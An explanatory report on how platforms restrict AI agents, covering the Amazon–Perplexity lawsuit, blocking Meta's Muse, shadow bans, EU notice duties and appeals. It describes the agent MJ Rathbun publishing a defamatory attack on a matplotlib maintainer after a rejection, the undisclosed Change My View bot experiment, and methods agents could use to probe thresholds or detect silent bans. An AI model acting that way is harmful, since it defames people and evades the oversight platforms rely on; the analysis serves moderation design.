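Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision made it harder for website owners to set terms for powerful agents (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

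On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026).

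The latest decision, reported on 1 December, removed parts of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The appeals court's reasoning suggests that the device could matter, because the main ground for the August decision would not apply to any device on which the Assistant reached Amazon through Perplexity's servers. Amazon still has to prove its claims, and no court has made a final ruling on whether Perplexity broke the law.

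### Contracts, blocks and identification

A marketplace can forbid agents in the terms that customers accept, and Sheridan and colleagues advise retailers to make such terms explicit and conspicuous. Enforcing them is hard because the clearest claim for breach is against the customer, who agreed to the terms, and few shops want to sue their customers. The agent's maker may never have agreed to any terms, in which case the marketplace would have to argue that the maker wrongfully caused customers to break their contracts.

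Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), warns that if every website could create legal barriers through its terms, people would risk liability for ordinary browsing unless they checked each site's rules first. But he also says that Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and that website owners need legal power against hostile visitors. Techdirt adds that a company's lawyers could frighten users with a letter without going to court, and that public anger is probably the main thing stopping Amazon from trying this.

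#### Blocking the agent and sparing the customer

A platform can use technical measures to block agents without winning a lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit decided that Amazon probably couldn't use hacking law against Perplexity, but it did not order Amazon to admit agents. Amazon began blocking Meta's general-purpose agent Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined its request to remove Amazon's store from the agent. Meta had launched Muse twelve days earlier, and it had already topped Apple's US chart of free apps.

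People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking the store's conditions of use. This is much milder than suspending the customer, who keeps her account, learns why the purchase stopped, and can finish it herself. But the notice doesn't help a customer whom the software mistakes for an agent because she uses the keyboard instead of a mouse, so the marketplace should offer a quick way to continue.

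Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and apparently captures customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. This addresses the fear that the agent might reveal a password in a message, but it also confirms that Meta's system holds the credentials, which a security breach could expose. Muse can pay with a single-use card number, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, so a stolen number would be of little use to a thief.

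Meta may also be in a weaker legal position than Perplexity. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Muse runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer usually hosted on a company's servers. If Muse's requests go from Meta's servers to Amazon's, Meta can't claim the protection Perplexity got from the route its requests took.

Blocking works only while the marketplace can recognise the agent. Amazon says it had to build new detection systems to filter out Comet's traffic. An agent maker that expects to lose access has good reason to make its software look more like a person, which would make the marketplace more likely to block real people by mistake.

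#### Asking agents to say what they are

Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a short text in their web requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. The cryptographic signatures described earlier would be harder to fake. In the fraud example, identification would let the marketplace separate the new agents from the suspicious orders. If 90% of the agents identified themselves, the software would still flag about 97 honest orders along with the 10 fraudulent ones. About 9% of the flagged orders would then be fraudulent, just below the threshold for blocking, so more than 90% of the agents would have to identify themselves for the signal to become useful again.

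Thieves could also log in to a stolen account with a well-known agent that identifies itself honestly, so the marketplace would still need to check identified agents for fraud. It could use signals that don't depend on typing, such as a new delivery address or an unusual purchase.

A marketplace that blocks agents as soon as they identify themselves can't realistically expect more than 90% of them to do so, as Perplexity's refusal to use an identifying name suggests.

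Other companies also restrict automated purchases. eBay's user agreement, as revised in February 2026, forbids "buy-for-me" agents, bots driven by language models and automated purchases without human review, unless eBay has given permission. Shopify, whose software runs many independent online shops, added a notice for automated visitors in 2025 that ruled out completing a payment without a final review step. eBay's rule is stricter because it covers automated access in general, while Shopify's notice leaves more room for an agent to compare products and fill a basket. Shopify's notice is also in robots.txt, a file that states what a site permits but can't stop a program that ignores it.

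A final human check suits marketplaces better than forums, because a marketplace doesn't need to know who writes an account's posts. If a customer unlocks her phone to approve a kettle at 35 euros, the marketplace has good evidence that she agreed to the purchase, and it hardly matters who searched for the kettle. She loses some convenience, especially if she wanted the agent to buy a ticket the moment sales opened. The check also doesn't restore the advertising revenue a marketplace loses when agents browse in place of customers.

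Amazon's own agents make its motives harder to judge. Its Buy for Me tool shops on other companies' sites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Amazon can fairly say that it follows the identification rule it wants Meta to follow. But brands have to act to keep Amazon's agent out, while Amazon complains that Meta entered its store without asking. A marketplace would be more convincing if its own agent followed the permission rule it sets for others.

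### Access through an API

An API can remove much of the conflict over logins. Instead of giving an agent her password, a customer can approve a separate credential that allows only certain actions, such as searching and placing orders below 200 euros. The marketplace knows which developer's software is acting and for which customer. If the agent misbehaves, the marketplace can cancel that credential without affecting the customer's account or the developer's other users. But this requires the platform's cooperation, and the platform sets the price and conditions.

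X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has detailed rules of this kind. Its automation rules, as they stood in 2025, covered four matters:

- **Labels and responsibility.** An automated account can carry a label that names the human-run account behind it. Developers who run bots through the API have to make clear what the account is and who is responsible for it.
- **Permitted automation.** Accounts may post useful information automatically, such as weather warnings, and may reply to people who have asked for a reply. A bot that writes its replies with AI needs X's written approval first.
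- **Banned behaviour.** Automated likes, bulk following, automated posts about trending topics and unsolicited replies triggered by keywords are all against the rules. So is automating the website with a script instead of using the API.
- **Sanctions.** X can filter an account's posts out of search results, suspend the developer's app or suspend the accounts themselves. It warns that scripting the website may lead to permanent suspension.

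Most of these rules cover actions that X can count, so it seldom has to decide whether a machine wrote a post. The water-filter account would break the rule on unsolicited replies if it replied to every new X post that mentioned camping, even if a person had written each recommendation in advance. X can contact someone through the linked human account, but the link shows only that somebody controls both accounts. An operator who wants to hide can register a second person's account or leave out the label.

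X's ban on scripting its website steers automation towards the API, where X can identify it by its key, charge for it and cut it off. The ban works less well when the API is expensive. A small developer who can't afford access can give up, or automate an ordinary browser and hope that X doesn't notice.

X's dispute with Eliza Labs shows how much power this gives the platform. Eliza Labs develops ElizaOS, free software for building AI agents, many of which post on X. In June 2025 X suspended the accounts of the company and its founder, Shaw Walters. Eliza Labs sued X in August under competition law, alleging that X had collected technical information from the company, demanded about $50,000 a month for a licence, and launched similar AI products after removing it from the platform.

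The case ended without a court ruling on whether X had enforced its rules, shut out a competitor, or both, so the allegations remain one side's account. Because X owned the API, set the price and had an interest in rival AI products, an outsider couldn't tell its motives from the suspension alone. If X had published its reasons for the suspension, including the rule and the posts that broke it, both sides could have tested those reasons.

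The suspension was also a blunt way to control agents. ElizaOS is open source, so anyone who already had a copy could keep running agents with it through their own accounts. If X was concerned about spam from those agents, acting against the accounts and keys that sent it would have been more direct than removing the developer.

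## Silent and announced restrictions

When a platform publishes its reasons for a restriction, outsiders can test them, but the operator of an unwanted agent can also learn from them. If the hypothetical forum tells the operator of the water-filter account that it banned the account for replying within seconds of a new thread, the operator can make the next account wait ten minutes before replying. For this reason, many platforms have restricted accounts without telling their owners.

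### Forms of silent restriction

In a full shadow ban, the forum's software shows an account's posts to their author but hides them from everyone else. The only sign the author sees is that nobody replies.

Silent restrictions are older than the web. In the mid-1980s, the "twit bit" in the bulletin-board software Citadel let a user read public discussions but hid that user's messages from everyone else. The term "shadow ban" probably comes from moderators of the website Something Awful in 2001. In 2006 Michael Pryor described a similar feature in the project-management program FogBugz. He argued that troublemakers leave when nobody replies to them, and that when spammers come back to check, their spam appears to still be there. Reddit used shadow bans against spam in its early years. It introduced account suspensions in 2015 to replace them, but moderators can still hide a user's posts within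 their own communities.

Some silent restrictions are partial. A platform can lower an account's posts in rankings and search results, so that they stay visible but few people come across them. It can also load every page slowly for that account, so that the site seems broken and the user gives up.

Online games often combat cheating software by recording violations, waiting, and then banning many accounts at once. Account owners learn about the ban but can't easily tell which of their actions caused it. On a forum, the accounts can keep posting publicly during the delay unless the forum software hides their posts. If the forum detects 180 agents a day and bans them in a weekly batch, each agent posts for another 3.5 days on average. The agents detected each day therefore post for a total of 630 agent-days, where an agent-day is one agent active for one day.

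### What an operator learns from a notice

Richie (2025), who runs a forum on the Discourse software, holds each newcomer's first post for approval, so readers never see the spam. But Discourse emails spammers when a moderator deletes their accounts, and Richie complained that determined spammers then sign up again. The email "simply instructs them to come right back", according to a comment in the same discussion, *Can we turn off emails to deleted users*.

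In *Should Discourse notify users when accounts are deleted for spam?*, a 2026 discussion, one participant liked the notification emails but asked whether a good-faith user would really be flagged by the software and then banned by an administrator. Both would have to be wrong, which is less likely than one being wrong, but their errors aren't independent if the administrator sees the software's flag first and tends to accept it.

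A notice also helps an operator find the forum's thresholds. Suppose the forum bans accounts that exceed a daily number of comments, and the operator knows only that the limit is between 1 and 64. The operator runs an account at 33 comments a day. If the forum bans it, the limit is 32 or lower, and if not, it is 33 or higher. Each test halves the range, so six tests find the exact limit. With same-day notices, this takes six days. If bans are silent and the operator needs two weeks to tell whether each account was banned, it takes 12 weeks.

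This advantage shrinks when accounts are easy to get. The operator can run 63 accounts at once, one at each rate from 2 to 64 comments a day, and find the limit in a single round. Keeping the restriction silent then delays that discovery by two weeks instead of 11 or 12.

A notice that names the signal behind a ban saves the operator the tests needed to find it. If one of ten suspected signals caused the ban, the operator can find it in at most four tests by changing half of the remaining signals each time.

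### Learning against an opponent who adapts

Strategic classification is a branch of machine-learning theory about people or programs that change their behaviour to get a better decision. For example, a loan applicant might open extra credit cards to raise a credit score without becoming any more likely to repay. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, model the problem as a game with many rounds. Applied to a forum, each round works as follows:

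1. The forum publishes a rule that accepts some patterns of behaviour and rejects others.
2. A new account arrives. If the rule would reject its usual behaviour, it switches to an accepted pattern, provided one is within its reach.
3. The forum sees only the behaviour after the switch, decides, and then learns whether the decision was right.

Let Δ be the largest number of alternative patterns that any account can switch to. Suppose the forum is choosing between about ten candidate rules, one of which never makes a mistake. If accounts couldn't switch, the forum could follow the majority vote of the remaining rules and discard those that were wrong. Each mistake would eliminate at least half of the remaining rules, so the forum would make at most three mistakes.

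When accounts can switch, this method can fail in every round. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that an adversary can force at least Δ − 1 mistakes on any method that picks its rules predictably. Roughly, an unwanted agent moves to whichever disguise the current rule accepts, so a mistake may expose only that disguise.

Picking rules at random can help, depending on when the forum draws the rule. If accounts know the probability that each pattern will pass but must choose their behaviour before the draw, the forum does about as badly as with predictable rules. If the forum draws the rule first and shows it to the account, the forum's average number of mistakes over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed rule or falls below it.

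The forum does better when it shows its rule because, as Ahmadi and colleagues explain, the forum and the accounts can then cooperate against the adversary who chooses which accounts arrive. For example, an honest newcomer who can see the rule can make the small change needed to pass.

These results support changing the rules unpredictably more than keeping them secret. They don't directly compare silent and announced bans, because accounts in the model always know the rule or the odds. The forum in the model also learns the truth after every decision, which a forum without review never does. Ahmadi and colleagues cite one earlier paper that found randomness or noise can improve accuracy when the decision depends on a single trait, and another that gave conditions under which openness is better.

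### Silence on the hypothetical forum

Suppose the hypothetical forum uses the loose threshold, silently bans all 376 accounts it flags each day, and reviews none of them. Suppose also that agents notice the ban after one day and people after 14, and that the forum restores people as soon as they complain. This leaves out any wait for an appeal, which would lengthen a person's ban under either policy.

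Each day's bans then waste 180 × 1 = 180 agent-days and silence people for 196 × 14 = 2,744 person-days, or about 15 person-days for every agent-day wasted. If the software flags different people each day, then by Little's law 2,744 people, or 28% of the forum's 9,800, are under a silent ban at any time.

Under the strict threshold, agents waste 140 agent-days and people are silenced for 686 person-days, so about 7% of people are under a ban at any time. That is a big improvement, but people still lose almost five days for each day an agent wastes.

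The same comparison works for any forum. Let *p* be the precision of the list, Tₐ and Tₚ the number of days that agents and people take to notice, Hₐ the harm an agent does in a day of visible posting, and Hₚ the harm to a person of a day's silence. Silence is better than an immediate notice when

p × Tₐ × Hₐ > (1 − p) × Tₚ × Hₚ

If a day of agent posting and a day of wrongful silence are equally harmful, this simplifies to

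p > Tₚ / (Tₐ + Tₚ)

With the numbers above, the list needs a precision of 14/15, or 93%. The strict list has 74%.

Even this estimate overstates the benefit of silent bans, because it assumes that a silently banned account would otherwise have been posting in public. An operator with dozens of accounts can leave the banned one posting where no one else can see it while the others keep posting publicly, and loses only a little computing time.

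### Checking for a silent ban

An agent can check whether others can see its comments by posting one and looking for it in the thread while logged out. If the forum shows threads only to members, the agent can check from a second account.

Twitter users didn't have to write such a program, because public websites checked accounts for them. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, adapted one site's method into a crawler that tested about 100 profiles a second from 86 machines. They reported no attempt by Twitter to slow it down. At that speed, an operator could check 500,000 accounts in under an hour and a half.

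If the forum's agents checked themselves every hour, the loose list would waste only 7.5 agent-days a day instead of 180, but people would still lose 2,744 person-days. The list would need a precision of 99.7% for silent restrictions to be worthwhile.

An agent can also infer a ban from missing replies. If 30% of its comments normally get a reply, the chance that nine in a row get none is about 4%, so an agent that posts ten comments a day has good reason to suspect a ban within a day. Members who rarely get replies notice much later. Someone who normally gets a reply to one comment in 20 would need 63 unanswered comments in a row to reach the same 4%.

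The forum can make hidden posts harder to detect by still showing them to visitors from the author's own internet address, or to a random tenth of all visitors. The operator can respond by checking from several addresses. Ranking a post lower is harder to detect than hiding it, because the post stays up and the operator has to compare how many people see it with earlier figures. But a lower-ranked post still reaches some readers.

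#### Agents that met silent bans

The clearest example of silent restriction comes from the undisclosed experiment on Change My View. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers tried to launch received shadow bans within two weeks. The researchers found out about the bans, but the article does not explain how or when.

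The remaining 13 accounts continued posting. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* dates the project from November 2024 to March 2025. The Decoder counted 1,783 comments, 137 of which earned the mark users award to arguments that changed their view. Ho gives an average of 10 to 15 posts a day for the 13 accounts, which must be their combined total, since 1,783 comments over four months is about 15 a day.

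Silent restriction stopped about 60% of the accounts early, but the rest were enough for the experiment to continue. An announced ban might have stopped the same accounts, so the case does not show how much the silence helped. The researchers also reviewed the comments before posting them, so these accounts had more human supervision than many agents have. There seems to be no well-documented case of an agent discovering its own shadow ban without human help.

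#### People who missed them

Andy Bowen, a British Reddit user, took a year to find out that other users couldn't see his comments. According to the BBC's *The Redditor who accidentally spent a year talking to himself* (2019), he kept posting and assumed that he was dull. Some of the hidden comments answered questions on a diabetes forum, including one from a person who had received only one other response. A moderator later told him that Reddit had linked him to an address or account it had blocked to stop attacks on the site. Once he contacted support, Reddit fixed the problem within about six hours.

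A few such cases can raise the average considerably. If one in 100 wrongly banned people takes a year to notice and the rest take 14 days, the average is about 17.5 days.

An announced restriction can hide a silent one. In *Reddit Shadowbans*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, a user describes editing a comment while using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another address. Reddit locked the account and emailed instructions to change the password. The user did so and added a second login step, then discovered that the system had also imposed a shadow ban. The email had given a complete set of steps, so the user had little reason to suspect a second restriction.

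### Shadow banning on Twitter

Twitter said in 2018 that it didn't shadow ban anyone, and blamed bugs for some users' reduced visibility. It was using a narrow definition, under which a tweet wasn't shadow-banned if readers could still find it on its author's own page. Le Merrer and colleagues used a broader one and tested more than 2.5 million profiles in April 2020 for three restrictions:

- **Suggestion ban.** Twitter never suggests the user when someone types a search or a mention.
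- **Search ban.** The user doesn't appear in search results, even for the exact username.
- **Ghost ban.** Other people see "This tweet is unavailable" in place of the user's tweets in a thread.

The study counted a Twitter account as shadow-banned if its tests found at least one restriction. The tests detected restrictions that were in force, so false positives were not a problem, but Twitter may have had other restrictions that the tests missed.

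The sample started with accounts from four groups, then added the users they replied to or retweeted, and then the users those users replied to or retweeted. Each group's percentages therefore describe its members and the users connected to them through replies and retweets.

| Starting accounts | Profiles in the sample | Shadow-banned, average share |
|---|---|---|
| Random users with accounts from before late 2015 | 424,489 | 2.34% |
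| Accounts that a bot-tracking site listed as "trollbots" | 1,179,949 | 1.97% |
| Famous accounts | 908,131 | 0.74% |
| Members of the French parliament | 348,640 | 0.50% |

Silent restrictions were rare among public figures and slightly less common around the listed bots than around random users. The bot comparison is weak evidence about bots themselves, because most profiles in that sample were other users the bots had interacted with, and the tracking site's list could be wrong. Still, it does not support the idea that Twitter used silent restrictions mainly against automation.

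Le Merrer and colleagues found that the mildest restriction was the most common, with 41,071 suggestion bans, 23,219 search bans and 3,681 ghost bans. Nearly all ghost-banned accounts also had the other two bans. This fits a policy of increasing penalties, but the study captured accounts at only one point in time.

#### Testing the bug explanation

Le Merrer and colleagues found that shadow-banned accounts were clustered, whereas a bug that hit users at random would have spread them evenly. In one neighbourhood of 703 accounts, 45.4% were shadow-banned. If every account had the same 2.34% chance of a restriction, as the random-bug model assumes, the probability of that would be about 10⁻³¹⁵. An account with a shadow-banned neighbour had a 9.3% chance of being shadow-banned itself, about four times the average.

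They then fitted a model borrowed from epidemics, in which 1.5% of accounts start out restricted and each passes the restriction to a neighbour with a probability of about 9.6%. This model matched the data much better. The better match doesn't prove that Twitter restricted people because of their contacts. People who write about similar things also reply to each other, so a rule against some kind of post would produce the same clusters.

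The study also shows only that a bug affecting users at random is implausible, so it can't rule out other kinds. Discord's image-matching error hit users who had posted similar pictures, and a mistake of that kind on Twitter would probably have hit groups of connected users.

A classifier that used only public profile data identified shadow-banned accounts with 80.6% accuracy, on test data where half the accounts were shadow-banned. Le Merrer and colleagues hoped that websites that check for shadow bans could use such predictions instead of testing Twitter directly. But if 2.34% of users are shadow-banned and the classifier is equally accurate for banned and unbanned accounts, only about 9% of the accounts it flags would be shadow-banned. A direct test is much better for users who want to know whether they are shadow-banned.

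### Whether explanations change behaviour

Announcing a restriction might also reduce later violations by showing people what they did wrong. Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, studied 32 million Reddit posts and found that explaining a removal was associated with lower odds that the user's later posts would also be removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators, so a forum with few moderators could send them automatically.

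This was an observational study, and moderators may have explained their decisions mostly to people who seemed willing to listen. J. Nathan Matias tested a related question in a randomised experiment, published in 2019 as *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions*. In a Reddit science community with 13 million subscribers, he randomly chose which discussions displayed the community's rules. Displaying the rules raised newcomers' compliance by more than eight percentage points and their participation by 70% on average. The experiment shows that stating rules in advance can improve compliance, but it doesn't show that explanations reduce repeat violations.

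Both studies are about people, so they can help a forum estimate how much silence harms its human members, but not how unwanted agents will respond. An explanation is probably also useful to the operator of a permitted agent, who can use it to change the agent's instructions. A hostile operator can use the same information to avoid detection.

### The duty to give reasons in the European Union

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which include forums, to give affected users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content or accounts for being illegal or breaking the service's terms. The duty covers removals, suspensions and lower ranking, and the law's introductory text names shadow banning as an example of reduced visibility. The statement has to include:

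- the restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts
- the facts behind the decision
- whether the service used automated means
- the law or rule that the user broke
- how to challenge the decision

The service has to send the statement by the day the restriction starts. The statement has to be as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances and detailed enough for the user to challenge the decision effectively. The user here is a person or organisation, so when the restricted account belongs to an agent, the statement is for its operator.

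The duty doesn't apply if the service has no electronic contact details for the user, which could be the case for an agent that registered with only a key. It also doesn't apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which the introductory text connects with intentional manipulation, such as the use of bots or fake accounts.

The exception for bulk content would probably cover a network of 40 disguised accounts that advertise a water filter hundreds of times a day, but it would be hard to apply if each account recommended the filter only once a month. Undisclosed automation alone isn't enough for the exception. The accounts in the Change My View experiment, for example, were deceptive, but they weren't commercial and together posted only about 15 comments a day.

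The exception also depends on what the content really is. If the forum silently bans a member whom its software mistook for a spammer, the exception seems not to apply. With the strict threshold, about one in four silent bans would be a mistake of this kind.

Courts have begun to apply the duty. In 2024 a Dutch user of X sued under the European small claims procedure after the company reduced his account's visibility without properly explaining why. X argued that its terms allowed it to change users' access at any time. The Amsterdam District Court ruled for the user and held that those clauses were not binding under EU consumer law. The ruling doesn't bind courts in other countries, but it shows that a general clause in a platform's terms may not be enough to justify a restriction.

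The duty is hard to enforce when users don't know about a restriction. It also covers only penalties for breaking the rules, and a platform can describe lower ranking as a judgement about relevance instead. Friedmann (2026), in *Great Disappearance Acts*, reviewed China's rules on recommendation algorithms and the EU's separate AI Act, and found that both only partly address shadow banning and leave gaps in transparency and redress. Friedmann also noted that the United States has no comparable regulation. The First Amendment restricts the government, so it doesn't give users a right to visibility on a private platform.

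### When a notice provokes an attack

Notices also carry a risk for the people who send them. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. His note, reproduced in DeepakNess's *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*, said that the account's website identified it as an AI agent and that the task was for human contributors.

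About 30 minutes later, the agent linked to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of Shambaugh's first post, the agent had searched his past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy and accused him of prejudice and fear of competition. He said it had also looked up personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

The notice was ordinary. Matplotlib required a human who could show they understood any new code, and the maintainers had set this task aside to help beginners learn. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that preparing the task had taken him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone. One reader of his blog argued that he could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code for that reason, without mentioning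 who wrote it. But the maintainers had not yet reached that conclusion when he rejected the code, so the reason would have been false and would have misled any human who read the thread.

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw about the agent's public attack took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its post. He pointed out that the damage might have been worse for someone less prepared. He already knew he was dealing with an agent, and he had time to publish a reply the same day.

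#### How independent the agent was

The agent was active on GitHub at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. Regular activity shows that software was running, but an operator could still have sent an instruction during those hours. Willison (2026) thought the agent could have made the attack by itself but noted that it would also be trivial for a person to prompt it to do so.

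The operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of Shambaugh's fourth post, the operator usually told the agent to answer comments without asking. The operator also published the agent's personality file, which included instructions to hold strong opinions and push back when people tried to intimidate it, as quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh believed this account, but others can't easily check it, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* describes the event as an allegation.

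#### What the case means for a forum

One attack is weak evidence of how often notices provoke agents. On 14 November 2026, Matias (2026) was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents. Even a very low rate could matter, though. If one notice in 10,000 led to an attack and the forum notified 180 agents a day, its moderators could expect an attack about every eight weeks.

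A silent ban might not prevent this. MJ Rathbun's scheduled jobs checked for mentions and responses, and an agent that checks its own visibility could be just as provoked by a ban it discovered itself. A simpler protection is to send notices from a shared forum account, without a moderator's name. GitHub displayed Shambaugh's name on the closed request, which gave the agent someone to research.

The forum can also decline to argue by naming one route for challenges in its notice and ignoring replies sent anywhere else. The operator of MJ Rathbun eventually told it to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers, according to one of the agent's comments, but by then the attack was already public.

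### Delayed and partial notice

A forum can choose how soon to send notice of a ban. The next table uses the same assumptions as before, with agents noticing a hidden ban after one day and people after 14 days, unless a notice reaches them first.

| Policy | Loose: agent-days wasted | Loose: person-days silenced | Strict: agent-days wasted | Strict: person-days silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 180 | 2,744 | 140 | 686 |
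| Notice after three days | 180 | 588 | 140 | 147 |
| Notice after one day | 180 | 196 | 140 | 49 |
| Immediate notice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Announcing a restriction after one day wastes as much of the agents' time as never announcing it, and places one-fourteenth of the burden on people. A longer delay gains nothing, because the agents already know they are restricted by then. For agents that check for restrictions every hour, the useful delay is at most an hour.

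When the delay is no longer than agents take to notice the restriction, both groups lose the same number of days. A silent restriction is then preferable if p > Hₚ / (Hₐ + Hₚ), which is the same as the cost rule for thresholds. If a day of wrongful restriction is nine times as harmful as a day of agent posting, the list needs a precision above 90% for any delay this short. If the two are equally harmful, the list needs a precision above 50%, so the strict list qualifies for a one-day delay and the loose list, at 48%, narrowly fails.

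Under EU law, even a one-day delay in sending notice would generally be too long unless one of the exceptions applies. A forum with users in the EU therefore has more freedom over the content of a notice than over its timing.

A forum could tell the member that the account appears to be automated, name the rule, list the affected posts, and explain how to respond, while keeping the exact signals and thresholds secret. An operator would still learn that the forum had caught the account, and could use that to search for the threshold. But the operator would have to work out which signal mattered, and the forum could spoil some of the operator's tests by changing the threshold at random. If the comment limit moved between 20 and 40 a day, an operator who wanted to avoid bans would have to stay at or below 20.

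A notice with too little detail doesn't help an innocent person contest a restriction. Grant (2024), in *Notify users if their account is deleted*, proposed that the mapping project OpenStreetMap email users whose accounts it removes. The draft email described the removal as "likely due to a violation" of the terms and listed various forbidden activities. A mapper whom an administrator had mistaken for an advertiser would learn that the account was gone, which is better than silence, but wouldn't know which edit to defend. A link to the edit would help the mapper and reveal little to a spammer, who already knows which edits were advertisements.

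The forum can tell the operator of a registered agent exactly which limit the agent broke, and give anonymous accounts only the general notice. The registered operator can then fix the problem quickly, and risks losing the registration by abusing the information. The extra detail would give operators another reason to register.

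## Slow appeals

A notice that explains how to appeal helps only if somebody reads the appeals. On the hypothetical forum, the same moderators check flags and hear appeals, so time spent on one delays the other. An appeal also takes longer than a flag, because the moderator has to look at the account, read the owner's explanation, find out why the software acted, and write an answer. If the forum bans accounts automatically, the appeal may be the first time a person looks at the case. Automation then only postpones the work, and an innocent member stays locked out until a moderator hears the appeal.

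### Appeals on the hypothetical forum

Suppose an appeal takes two and a half times as long as an ordinary review. The moderators can do 200 reviews a day, so they can hear 80 appeals a day if they do nothing else. The forum uses the loose threshold, bans every flagged account automatically and sends a notice at once, so each day it bans 180 agents and 196 people. If 40% of the people and 10% of the agents appeal, the moderators receive 78 appeals from people and 18 from agents each day.

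The moderators therefore receive 96 appeals a day, 78 of them (81%) well-founded, and the backlog grows by 16 a day. After 60 days, they are deciding appeals that are ten days old. With a ten-day wait, about 780 wrongly banned people (78 × 10, by Little's law) are waiting at any time, or 8% of the forum's human members.

Many people won't bother to write an appeal, but an operator can have every agent write one for almost nothing. The table shows what happens when operators do this, and what the strict threshold would change.

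| | Loose, a tenth of agents appeal | Loose, every agent appeals | Strict, a tenth of agents appeal | Strict, every agent appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals a day | 96 | 258 | 34 | 160 |
| Well-founded share | 81% | 30% | 59% | 13% |
| Wrongly banned people heard a day | 65 | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Days until the wait reaches ten days | 60 | about 15 | never | 20 |

With the strict threshold, the moderators have time to spare as long as few agents appeal. If all the agents appeal, that spare time disappears, and seven out of eight appeals waste the moderators' time. A forum that plans its staffing around how often people appeal could be overwhelmed after one change to a popular agent program.

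The 118 wrongly banned people a day who don't appeal never appear in the queue. Some may miss the notice, and others may assume nobody will read their answer. In a month they would add up to 3,540 people, more than a third of the forum. Appeals fix only the mistakes people contest, so they can't make up for a list on which half the accounts are innocent.

### Appeals at Meta

Several people who say Meta wrongly banned them had their appeals refused quickly and could not appeal again. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells New York Times reporting on Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. In March, Meta flagged their accounts, which had nearly a million followers, for fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her she could not request another review.

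Other users got a decision within minutes. In CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations*, a Chicago teacher described an appeal that Meta denied too fast for a person to have read it. He and another user paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises direct support, and still got no help. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) collects similar cases, including a Toronto woman whose paid support turned out to be another chatbot.

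In several of these cases, users recovered their accounts after a journalist intervened, because a reporter's call gets a person to look at the case, as the appeal should have done. An Australian beautician got her account back after ABC News contacted Meta. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that celebrates Juneteenth in New York, sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but recovered her accounts only after the Times stepped in.

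Hackers had seized Rodney's accounts before Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. In a case like this, the software may have judged the material correctly, but the owner's defence is that somebody else posted it, and reviewing the same post again will not show that.

A Meta spokesman replied that the company's older tools had banned all five accounts the Times raised, and that its newer ones make fewer mistakes. Even if that is true, users banned by the older tools still need a working appeal process, and in March Meta said it would give AI more of the appeals work too.

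These stories come from the users themselves, and reporters hear mostly from people who believe they are innocent. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for human review of appeals, but that number doesn't measure how many bans were wrongful. The stories show that the process can fail badly, but not how often.

#### What the Oversight Board found

The Oversight Board, a panel that Meta created to review its content decisions, took up account bans for the first time in 2026. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (4 June 2026), it agreed that Meta was right to ban an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, whose owner had posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it.

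The members were much more critical of how Meta bans people in general. They had received over 750 public comments, many from users who said they couldn't appeal or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board called these reports anecdotal, but it concluded that an appeal is not effective if the company runs the decision through the same automated process again, "expecting different results with the same inputs". It wanted users to be able to give written reasons and people to review the borderline cases first, especially where a single violation leads to a permanent ban.

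The Board also found that Meta's penalties for Instagram accounts lack a temporary suspension. Meta stops accounts that break its rules from broadcasting live, a feature open only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers, and bans them after enough violations. The owner of the banned account had lost live broadcasting ten times and kept breaking the rules in ordinary posts. The Board suggested putting such accounts in read-only mode for a set period.

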